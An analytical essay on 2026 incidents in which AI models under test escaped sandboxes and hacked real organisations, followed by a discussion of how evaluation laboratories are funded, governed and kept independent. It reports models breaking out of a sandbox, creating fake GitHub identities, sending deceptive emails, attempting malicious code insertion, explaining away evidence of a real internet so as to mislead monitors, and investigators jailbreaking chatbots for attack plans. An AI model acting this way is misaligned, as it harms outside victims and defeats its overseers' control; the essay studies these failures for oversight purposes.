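*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported on 7 August that Irregular had declined to say whether the same flaw had affected any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A spokesperson said the investigation was still going on. Later that month, Irregular published its own account, which said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". But Google confirmed its three break-ins only on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report. Irregular then told Sabin that it had notified all the relevant developers in late July, so it appears to have known about Google when it refused to answer. Client confidentiality may explain the refusal, but the later statement still seems inaccurate, because Google had not yet confirmed its break-ins.

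Irregular's account had other problems. It traced the issue to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic described three incidents in three scenarios, and it gave no total number of incidents. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out that the company gave three explanations for the clash of names: human oversight, the obscurity of the real website, and the possibility that someone registers a matching name after the test is written. Irregular's plan to recheck names before each run would help mainly with the last. Woodward also complained that outsiders couldn't check anything in the post.

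Irregular says it disabled the evaluation, reviewed its logs, expanded manual review of what models do, and set up a team to challenge its own security assumptions. It plans to document each test's set-up with its customers and has promised a white paper on safe testing. By early November it hadn't announced a publication date.

### Two events with other causes

The breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, happened in OpenAI's own testing, without Irregular. OpenAI says it was running an internal hacking evaluation in a sandbox whose only outside link was a service for installing software packages. Its models found an unknown flaw in that service, got out, and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. This was a real escape, because nobody had left a connection open by mistake. An internal research model did most of the hacking, and OpenAI described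 the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker and worked with Hugging Face to investigate.

UK AISI's incident began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. The institute had intentionally given the models internet access and turned off some of their safeguards, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The models' task was to break into simulated networks. In 10 of 122 runs, models also acted against real people and organisations, according to the institute's figures in Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

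In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source software project, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. The models also created fake identities on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to project maintainers. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm. In one of its two actions, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

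The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. That was much faster than in the Irregular tests, but the activity had already gone on for three days. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August and published its findings the next day. It also changed its testing rules, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

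### Human error or bad conduct by the models?

One reading of the Irregular incidents is that people set up the tests badly and the models did as they were told. Capture-the-flag exercises require models to break into something. The models had been told they were offline, and test networks often contain realistic details, so a real company could look like part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic concluded that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Google didn't consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned either, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Irregular thought the episode revealed nothing notable about any particular model, since most leading models could have broken into such a poorly defended site. That is a fair point about the models'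 skill, but whether they should have stopped remains an open question.

The other reading is that the models' conduct once online was an important finding in itself. Anthropic largely accepted this view in September after a longer investigation. It said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It also identified biased reasoning in the models, which explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

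The strongest evidence comes from Mythos 5, which reasoned early in its run that publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. Anthropic later re-ran the model from several points in the transcript with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the earlier conversation, the copies were much more likely to recognise that the systems were real.

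The other two models are harder to judge. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. It assumed the company was a permitted target because the company had the right name and the model could reach it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so better instructions might have prevented the damage. The research model stopped by itself, but it carried on in most of the re-runs, so its stopping may have been luck. Google hasn't reported similar re-runs for Gemini, so its three stops could have been luck too.

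The UK AISI incident also makes it harder to blame everything on false instructions. The institute had told the models which networks to attack and had named some systems as off limits. It hadn't told them how they could use the internet, and it accepts that this omission may have contributed. About 8% of its runs led to unsanctioned action, compared with fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations. The tests were different, and one was meant to have internet access, so the gap doesn't mean the models had become worse.

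The two readings are compatible. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened in a properly sealed sandbox, which seems right, but the models' choices determined how much damage followed. Its September findings deserve more weight than its July ones because they rest on experiments and are less flattering to its products. A laboratory therefore can't count on a model to stop.

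Newer models seem better but still unreliable. Anthropic built a simulated test that couldn't be solved within the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a simulated repeat of the PyPI incident, the newer models did harm only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so it's unclear how they would behave on the real internet.

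### Who must isolate and watch the test?

The laboratory normally builds the sandbox, so it can best check that the sandbox is closed. The developer runs the model and can often read the transcripts. Either company could have caught the error in Irregular's tests, but neither did. Anthropic admits that both companies should have checked the connections beforehand, watched the tests as they ran and read more of the records afterwards.

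Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under new rules, which it described on 31 August. By default, the sandbox has no internet access except a link to the model, and the laboratory verifies this before every evaluation. Before the real test starts, the laboratory also has the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. It confirms that the task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task tends to look for a way out. The first Opus 4.7 incident fits this pattern, since the model turned to the real company after having trouble reaching the simulated one.

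The rules also cover the wording of the prompt. Anthropic wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the second statement is false, the model may conclude that the internet it has found is fake. The first wording still applies if someone has left the connection open.

During the test, a monitor has to follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the model exceeds the test's limits. Irregular says this is difficult because nearly everything a model does in a hacking test looks like an attack, and the incidents usually came after hundreds of steps. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this "seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services."

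Elze's criticism is reasonable for tests that are meant to be offline. Any outside connection is a fault in those tests, so the monitor doesn't have to distinguish good attacks from bad ones. Globes reports that experts interviewed by CNBC also thought monitoring could have caught the open connection in time. Irregular's argument is stronger for tests that need the internet, where the monitor has to determine whether each connection is allowed.

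A monitor that reads only the model's reasoning can also be misled. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the old transcripts, those that reviewed the chain of thought after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the internet as simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

Having the developer watch as well would add protection, but the developer could then study the test and prepare for it. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer would also need the testers' permission. A laboratory could resolve this by letting an automated monitor stop a run without showing the developer what the run contains.

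In August, OpenAI promised to review how it identifies risky tests and how it agrees with laboratories on their scope, isolation, monitoring and stopping conditions. Its own breach shows the limits of such agreements, because the models broke out of the Hugging Face sandbox even though it was closed. Anthropic has moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to stronger isolation and has its models look for weaknesses in that isolation.

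### Who tells the victims?

There was no agreed rule for notifying those affected, so practice varied. Anthropic contacted the three organisations itself. Google says it made sure the three in its case knew. OpenAI wrote that affected third parties "were notified" but didn't say by whom. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), UK AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had contacted.

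Victims need to be told quickly because they can't change stolen passwords or warn their customers about a break-in they don't know about. Anthropic sent notices three days after finding its first three incidents, which is fairly quick. But the earliest incident dated from April, so a company could have been exposed for about three months. The January victims weren't notified until at least August.

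When one faulty test affects several clients, the laboratory is well placed to coordinate the warnings, because each developer may know only about its own model. Irregular alerted OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic. It now wants organisations to agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts, which can contain a client's secrets and a victim's data.

### Who is liable?

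A victim could plausibly blame the laboratory for leaving the sandbox open or the developer for supplying a model with reduced safeguards. The contract between them may decide which of them ultimately pays, but the victim isn't a party to it. Criminal charges look harder to bring, since computer misuse laws in the United States and Britain generally require intent or knowledge, and the companies believed the tests were closed. A negligence claim would depend on whether the companies had taken reasonable care, not on their intent, and Anthropic's public list of missed precautions could help a claimant.

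Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that caused harm can't argue in their defence that it acted on its own, according to the security company ImmuniWeb. The law leaves open which company in a chain like Irregular's should pay.

It is also unclear whether any victim will sue. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta didn't answer Martin's questions in August about possible legal action or contact from law enforcement. Later that month, The Record found that neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had told regulators. Some victims may have suffered too little measurable loss to justify a lawsuit, though the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted might prove its loss more easily.

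## Who pays, and can a paid laboratory be independent?

In August, Irregular declined to say which other developers its faulty tests had affected. Those developers were also its customers. Client confidentiality is normal, but Irregular's job is to find out unwelcome things about its clients, and some of its findings matter to the public too. A laboratory might go easy on the companies that pay it. One that takes no fee has a milder version of this problem, because it still depends on the developer for access.

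### Where the money comes from

Irregular lives on developers' fees and investors' money. Kovacs reports in *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab* that the company claimed millions of dollars in annual revenue when it announced the funding. Investors have therefore probably supplied more of its money than customers, and they will expect the fees to grow. Vals AI, a for-profit startup that measures how well models handle the work of particular industries, is also expanding on venture capital. It grew from eight employees to about 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million round in August, according to CNBC (2026).

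Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded evaluators, who come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Accenture is large enough to survive easily without the fee. But it also has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies, and NPR found that neither company addressed the possible conflict in its press release. Anthropic says that in the long term such work should be funded from pooled or government sources.

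METR relies on donations. By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, roughly five times its contributions for all of 2024, CNBC reported. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and UK AISI. It also earns a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. METR refuses donations from employees of leading AI companies, and it took no payment for investigating OpenAI's Hugging Face breach.

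Gray Swan does paid work and also runs public tests, such as its Frontier Hazard Tracker, that it appears to fund itself. As a private company, it doesn't have to publish accounts, so outsiders can't tell how much of its income comes from the developers it ranks. The rankings also advertise its services, which gives Gray Swan a reason to keep them credible and perhaps a reason not to embarrass a good customer.

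Taxes pay for the government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI.

| Source of money | Example | Who could punish an unwelcome result, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Fees and venture capital | Irregular | The developer could end the contract or hire a rival; investors could decline to put in more money |
| Donations, with free model access | METR | The developer could withhold its next model or the free tokens; a donor could cut its grant |
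| Own funds for public tests, beside paid work | Gray Swan | The developer could take its paid work elsewhere or close the accounts used for testing |
| Taxes | UK AISI, CAISI | Politicians could cut the budget; the developer could refuse early access |

In every case the developer can hinder testing by withholding access, because no law requires it to hand over an unreleased model. Governments can also interfere with access, as the White House reportedly did with the British testers in September.

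A developer can also make its staff wary of helping evaluators. In the autumn OpenAI fired three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, an assessor who relies on conversations with employees will learn less if those employees are afraid to talk.

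### The conflict-of-interest argument

The argument against letting developers choose and pay their testers goes roughly like this:

1. The laboratory wants the developer to hire it again, or at least to let it test the next model.
2. The developer decides whether that happens.
3. The developer would rather the public read a reassuring report than an alarming one.
4. The laboratory can make a report more reassuring without writing anything false.
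5. Few outsiders can check the report.
6. So reports from such laboratories will tend to be more reassuring than they should be.

The first two premises are hard to deny. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". There are also so few leading developers that losing one as a client would hurt most laboratories.

The third is usually true of vulnerabilities, but a developer may want a high score on a capability test. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the research group Epoch AI built. Under their agreement, Epoch couldn't reveal the funding until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The model scored 25.2%, while earlier models had scored no more than 2%. OpenAI had seen many of the problems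 and solutions, although it had promised verbally not to train on them. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the score was accurate but couldn't vouch for it without a test on problems that OpenAI hadn't seen. The secrecy also hurt OpenAI, because it gave people a reason to doubt a result that may have been sound.

The fourth premise applies especially to AI testing because the tester decides which attacks to try, when to stop and how serious a finding is. A laboratory that didn't try very hard can truthfully write that it found no universal jailbreak in a week, and its testers may not notice that they could have tried harder.

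The fifth premise holds for most pre-release tests because the laboratory keeps its attack prompts secret and the developer may have changed the model since the test.

The conclusion describes only a tendency, so it can't show that any particular report is slanted. It also leaves out influences other than fees. METR has disclosed that it works in a shared research centre alongside some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its assessments had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy, but a field of a few dozen organisations can't avoid such ties altogether.

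### How good are the replies?

Defenders of paid testing often argue that a laboratory has reason to protect its reputation, because a report from one known for leniency is worth little. This incentive works if the people who rely on the reports choose the laboratory, or at least refuse reports from bad ones, as shops and inspectors do with UL's mark. When the developer chooses and nobody else insists on a particular laboratory, a reputation for leniency may attract more work than it drives away.

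Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had as much reputation to lose as any auditor, but it still approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron. Enron paid it about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Accenture similarly has two relationships with Anthropic. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the other services that auditors may sell to companies they audit, but there is no such rule for AI testing.

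A laboratory with several clients is in a better position because no single client can close it down. But Andersen had thousands of clients, and Enron's fees were under 1% of its worldwide revenue. The Houston office that handled the account depended on Enron much more heavily than the firm did. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the agency paid by companies plausibly had more business at stake. Having several clients would therefore help most if they were of similar size and didn't all want the same thing. AI developers compete, but none of them wants testers to become known for alarming reports.

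The strongest argument that a paid laboratory can be independent is that developers want to find flaws before attackers do. A developer that pays for a search has wasted its money if the laboratory reports nothing and a criminal finds the flaw a month later. OpenAI's own testers depend on it for their salaries, yet they seem to have found more flaws in GPT-6 Astra than the private organisations did. Being paid by the developer therefore doesn't appear to stop people from finding flaws, and better access may matter more than who pays.

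This reply is much stronger for private repair than for public reporting. While a flaw is secret and repairable, the developer and the laboratory both gain from a full and blunt account of it. Once the developer has repaired it, publication brings the developer some credit for openness and some embarrassment. If the developer can't repair it, or would have to delay a release to do so, publication does the developer almost nothing but harm. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) openly describes the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but the company had already stopped the attack. This is good evidence that OpenAI welcomes such findings, but much weaker evidence that it would welcome a public report on an unrepaired flaw. So a paid laboratory may give the developer a thorough report and the public a vague one, even if the same staff write both in good faith.

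A serious finding two days before a launch is bad news for somebody at the company, even if it is only reported privately. Contracts can help protect what a laboratory reports publicly. According to thezvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable.

At least one laboratory that charges no fees has published a finding that must have been unwelcome to developers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. OpenAI still signed a new agreement with METR in November, ITPro reported, so an unwelcome finding doesn't automatically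 end access. But METR is unusually well known, and dropping it would have made news. A small firm that depends on fees might be less confident that it could publish such a finding and keep its access.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best direct evidence on the conflict of interest comes from pollution control in Gujarat, India, where Duflo and colleagues worked with the state's regulator. Since 1996 the state had required certain highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The rules looked fairly strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports.

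The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the audit reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that an honest one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left about half under the usual system and changed several things for the rest:

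- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough for honest work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on how closely the readings matched the back-checks, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

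Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked factories under the usual system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual pollution in both groups. Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for soot and other particles in the air, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

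The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the factories in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some false reporting continued under the new system, and suspiciously many readings still fell just under the limit.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, mainly for factories far over the limit. Those factories had the most to fear from honest reports. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the average effect, which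 shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it had its own effect. The researchers also doubt that higher pay alone would have worked, because an unsupervised auditor could keep the extra money without doing better work. Auditors and back-checkers might also have started to collude over a period longer than two years.

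### What carries over to AI

The finding about firms that worked under both systems matters most for AI. Hiring honest experts isn't enough to ensure independence, since the same people may report differently when somebody else assigns and pays them. Gujarat also had certification, limits on how long an auditor could stay with a client, and severe penalties on paper, and auditors still invented readings. This is evidence against relying on licences alone to fix AI testing.

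The short time developers allow for audits is a problem roughly similar to the low price of audits. SecureBio, for example, had four days with Astra. If a central pool paid laboratories properly but secured them only four days with each model, it would still be paying for incomplete work.

Back-checks can only partly be applied to AI testing. A second laboratory could easily repeat a fixed set of attacks on a stored copy of the same model and compare success rates. But competent teams can find different jailbreaks in the same model, so a flaw that only the second team found wouldn't prove that the first had been dishonest. A pattern might emerge over many tests, but there would be few back-checks to draw on. If laboratories carried out 40 pre-release tests in a year and 20% were back-checked, that would give eight back-checks, spread over several laboratories.

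Paying a laboratory for accuracy is also awkward. A bonus for every confirmed flaw, as in a bug bounty, might lead it to spend its time on many small flaws instead of one difficult and dangerous one.

Random assignment would also be harder for AI testing than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms in the first year could do much the same job. A laboratory that specializes in biology can't stand in for one that specializes in network security, and a new tester needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year when auditors need this kind of learning time, which seems right for AI.

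No regulator has an established practice of punishing AI developers whose safeguards fail. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cleaned up because honest reports could lead to closure. An honest report on an AI model might lead only to bad publicity, which some developers would mind more than others.

We can infer almost nothing about AI testing from the size of the improvement. Auditing in Gujarat was so bad that it had a lot of room to improve, and there is no comparable evidence that AI testing laboratories invent their results. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries.

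### Separating the payer from the choice of laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse proposal, which Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh wrote in September 2026, comes closest to the Gujarat scheme. A federal body would accredit AI auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from developers who opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. The proposal partly aims to give new auditing firms a steady income. A laboratory that reported unfavorable findings about a developer would still get its fee, and the developer couldn't choose a more lenient laboratory next time.

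The opt-in fee is the scheme's weakest part. A developer could still respond to a bad report by leaving, which would take money from the clearinghouse and everyone it funds. A clearinghouse that depended on three or four large developers might therefore become cautious about criticizing them, much as a laboratory they paid directly might. Congress could reduce this danger by making participating developers commit for several years, or by letting government agencies buy models only from participants. Mandatory fees would be better still, but they would require a law.

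The proposal's four main recommendations don't include back-checks, although a body with direct oversight of auditors could presumably order them. The recommendations should include them. Duflo and colleagues regard the parts of their scheme as complementary, and without checks an assigned auditor with a guaranteed fee has little reason to work hard.

The clearinghouse would also be open to political pressure. One of the proposal's arguments for private auditors under federal oversight is that recent Supreme Court decisions have reduced the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body too, so a government that wanted a favoured company to pass, or a disfavoured one to fail, could pressure whoever assigns the auditors.

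Koivula and Tlaie proposed a different arrangement in 2025, a fund that developers would pay into but someone else would manage. The fund would set minimum qualifications for assessors, including a record in red teaming and good internal security, and keep a list of approved methods that could change over time. It would be quicker to set up than a federal body. It too would depend on voluntary contributions.

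Licensing, as in the FRONTIER Act, gives testers something to lose if they are lenient. Freedman, whose organisation helped to draft the bill, told CNBC that without government oversight testers could become dependent on large developers and "start rubber-stamping stuff". California's governor recently signed two bills, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI, that create a framework for licensed verifiers and a state register of AI auditors. But Freedman's organisation calls its design a marketplace. If developers still choose and pay their verifiers, a licence gives roughly the protection that certification gave in Gujarat, unless somebody regularly checks the verifiers' work.

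A tax-funded laboratory would take no money from developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded research centre for the Commerce Department. The centre would evaluate models, among other work, and could compete with industry for staff, but it would still need developers to supply unreleased models.

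### Full independence without access

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has tested models without any help from their developers. In spring 2026 its investigators tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). They randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bombing scenario and two to an attack on the electrical grid, MeriTalk (2026) reported. The safeguards on all four provided some resistance, but the investigators got past them with known jailbreak techniques. They obtained enough information for a plan in under 12 hours with each chatbot.

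They then consulted experts and visited sites to check the plans, according to AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). They judged the plans largely viable despite some mistakes, including inaccurate maps. The GAO published its report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, on 18 November, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026).

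The companies had no chance to prepare for the test, choose the tester or negotiate what the report would cover. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended. The GAO could therefore establish independently that a customer willing to spend a day could get dangerous help from each of these products. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, replied that it moderates paid American accounts like the GAO's less strictly than free or foreign ones, so the result may not hold for every user.

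The GAO couldn't say which chatbot was safest because it ran one test on each, with different scenarios, and it agreed with Anthropic that the results didn't support comparisons. It also couldn't say how much the chatbots helped. Anthropic pointed out that nobody had attempted the same plans with an ordinary search engine, and the GAO agreed that this would be useful but said it was outside the scope of its work. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that the GAO didn't always separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what the investigators had added.

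Without access, the investigators also couldn't see why a safeguard had failed. Two companies' chat histories had parts removed, and the GAO couldn't tell whether a safety system had removed them or something had gone wrong. A laboratory that could read the classifiers' decisions would probably have known within minutes.

The test had done little to help the companies fix their models, at least by the time the report came out. The public had been using the models for months, and the companies had already replaced or changed them. OpenAI reran the prompts behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses on the newer GPT-6 Astra and said Astra generally refused more. It judged that three of the original responses had broken its policies and reported that Astra refused the prompts behind them, but nobody outside the company checked. Anthropic said it couldn't verify the findings and asked the GAO for enough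 detail to reproduce them and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. UK AISI, by contrast, was meeting OpenAI about once a week while attacking the company's biological safeguards.

Covert tests would be a good way to check the work of paid laboratories. If a laboratory reported that a new model's safeguards had withstood 200 hours of attack, investigators posing as customers could try similar requests on the released version a few weeks later. They would need to run many tests on each model, and they could check only the laboratory's claims about the public version. A second laboratory, with the developer's permission, would still have to check its findings on versions with reduced safeguards.

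## Who governs the laboratory and decides what it may publish?

The Government Accountability Office could publish its findings on four chatbots without the companies' permission because it had signed no agreements with them. A laboratory that wants to see an unreleased model must sign a contract, which usually limits what it may examine and what it may say afterwards. The laboratory also sets its own rules, such as how much money it will take from developers and which contracts it will refuse.

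### The laboratory's own rules

A laboratory's legal form determines who can overrule its researchers. Irregular and Gray Swan are private companies, so their owners can replace the management or sell the business, possibly to a developer. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the four assessors it announced in November, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but staff who own shares now have a rough idea of what OpenAI might pay for them, which could matter more to them than any testing fee.

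A nonprofit has no shareholders for a developer to buy out. METR, Transluce and FAR.AI are American nonprofits, so they file yearly tax returns that anyone can read. The returns list directors, income and the highest salaries, but usually not the names of donors. FAR.AI also posts its returns and its application for tax exemption on its website, under *Financials and Transparency*. But a nonprofit's board usually picks its own successors, so outsiders can do little if the directors become too friendly with developers.

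Like METR, Transluce is accepting no payment for its current work at OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. FAR.AI does take developers' money, but its policy, *We are committed to transparency*, limits the total to 10% of its annual revenue, including money from charities acting on a developer's behalf. With that cap, FAR.AI could survive losing every developer it works for. The cap may not be enough to keep each team honest, since one team can still depend on a single client, as Arthur Andersen's Houston office did.

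FAR.AI also keeps the right to publish anything that doesn't disclose confidential information, and it has turned down contracts that restricted this right. It may withhold a finding to prevent harm, for example while a vulnerability remains unpatched, but not to protect a company from its competitors. This rule is sensible, but each contract still has to define "confidential".

Accounting has much stricter rules on staff independence than AI testing does. An American accounting firm generally can't audit a company whose finance chief worked on that audit within the past year, and the auditors can't own the company's shares. No such law covers AI testing, where people often move between developers and testing laboratories. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. Former employees may still own shares in the developer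 that are worth far more than a nonprofit salary. A careful laboratory would make them sell the shares or keep them from testing that developer's models.

OpenAI has its own protocols for embedded assessors, which cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. It consulted the assessors when it wrote these protocols. Even so, the company being assessed is helping to write the kind of rules that Congress and regulators wrote for auditors.

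### What the four November agreements cover

OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire concern alignment and monitoring much more than security flaws. Contracts for ordinary security testing are seldom public, so these agreements are the best public example of the terms a developer offers. The table uses descriptions by OpenAI and the assessors, as reported by ITPro, thezvi, UA.News and Transluce.

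| Laboratory | What it will examine | What it may see | Which staff it may talk to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Relevant code and data, training results, reasoning traces, unfinished versions of models | People OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records | OpenAI's description mentions none |
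| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | Researchers who can provide context |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Model internals | OpenAI's researchers are its main audience |

OpenAI chose the reinforcement learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) for METR to examine. Within that run, METR may set its own priorities and decide what to search for, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote that this is narrower than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. METR had written in October that outside researchers would ideally have much the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A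 second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

Apollo's access covers only the claims, models and periods in its agreement. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work in which Apollo stress-tested OpenAI's anti-scheming training. That experience should help Apollo find problems, but it also means Apollo is assessing a company with which it has published research, which many auditors would want to disclose.

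Transluce's staff were due to start six weeks of work in early December. They can read raw chains of thought and use some of their own tools. They can also ask for more access, which OpenAI may grant or refuse. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it didn't get. It says this access isn't comparable to an employee's. It intends to return in early 2027 for about eight weeks, with broader access and information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

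Goodfire's agreement is the least like an audit. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs and will publish some of what they learn. Thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems fair because OpenAI is mainly buying help, though that help may well make models safer.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objects that OpenAI offered each assessor different terms and kept the final say over much of what they investigate. Different terms seem reasonable for different jobs, since Goodfire needs access to a model's internals and Transluce needs test records. The final say is the more serious problem, because OpenAI can give less access to assessors who ask more awkward questions. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

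### Can OpenAI suppress a conclusion?

OpenAI can't remove Apollo's findings merely because they are unfavourable, but it can ask Apollo to take out the confidential evidence behind them. Apollo might then report, for example, that training had rewarded models for getting round their safeguards, but without the transcripts others would need to judge that claim. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo plans two reports, and each will list the questions it couldn't answer.

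Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it first and may request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". The second category is very wide, since nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. Transluce can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An internal model did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face breach, so an assessor under such terms couldn't have told the public about the danger even if it had spotted it beforehand.

 

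The complete, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and to the committee. A manager who dislikes a finding therefore can't keep it from the board, but outsiders still have to trust the committee to act.

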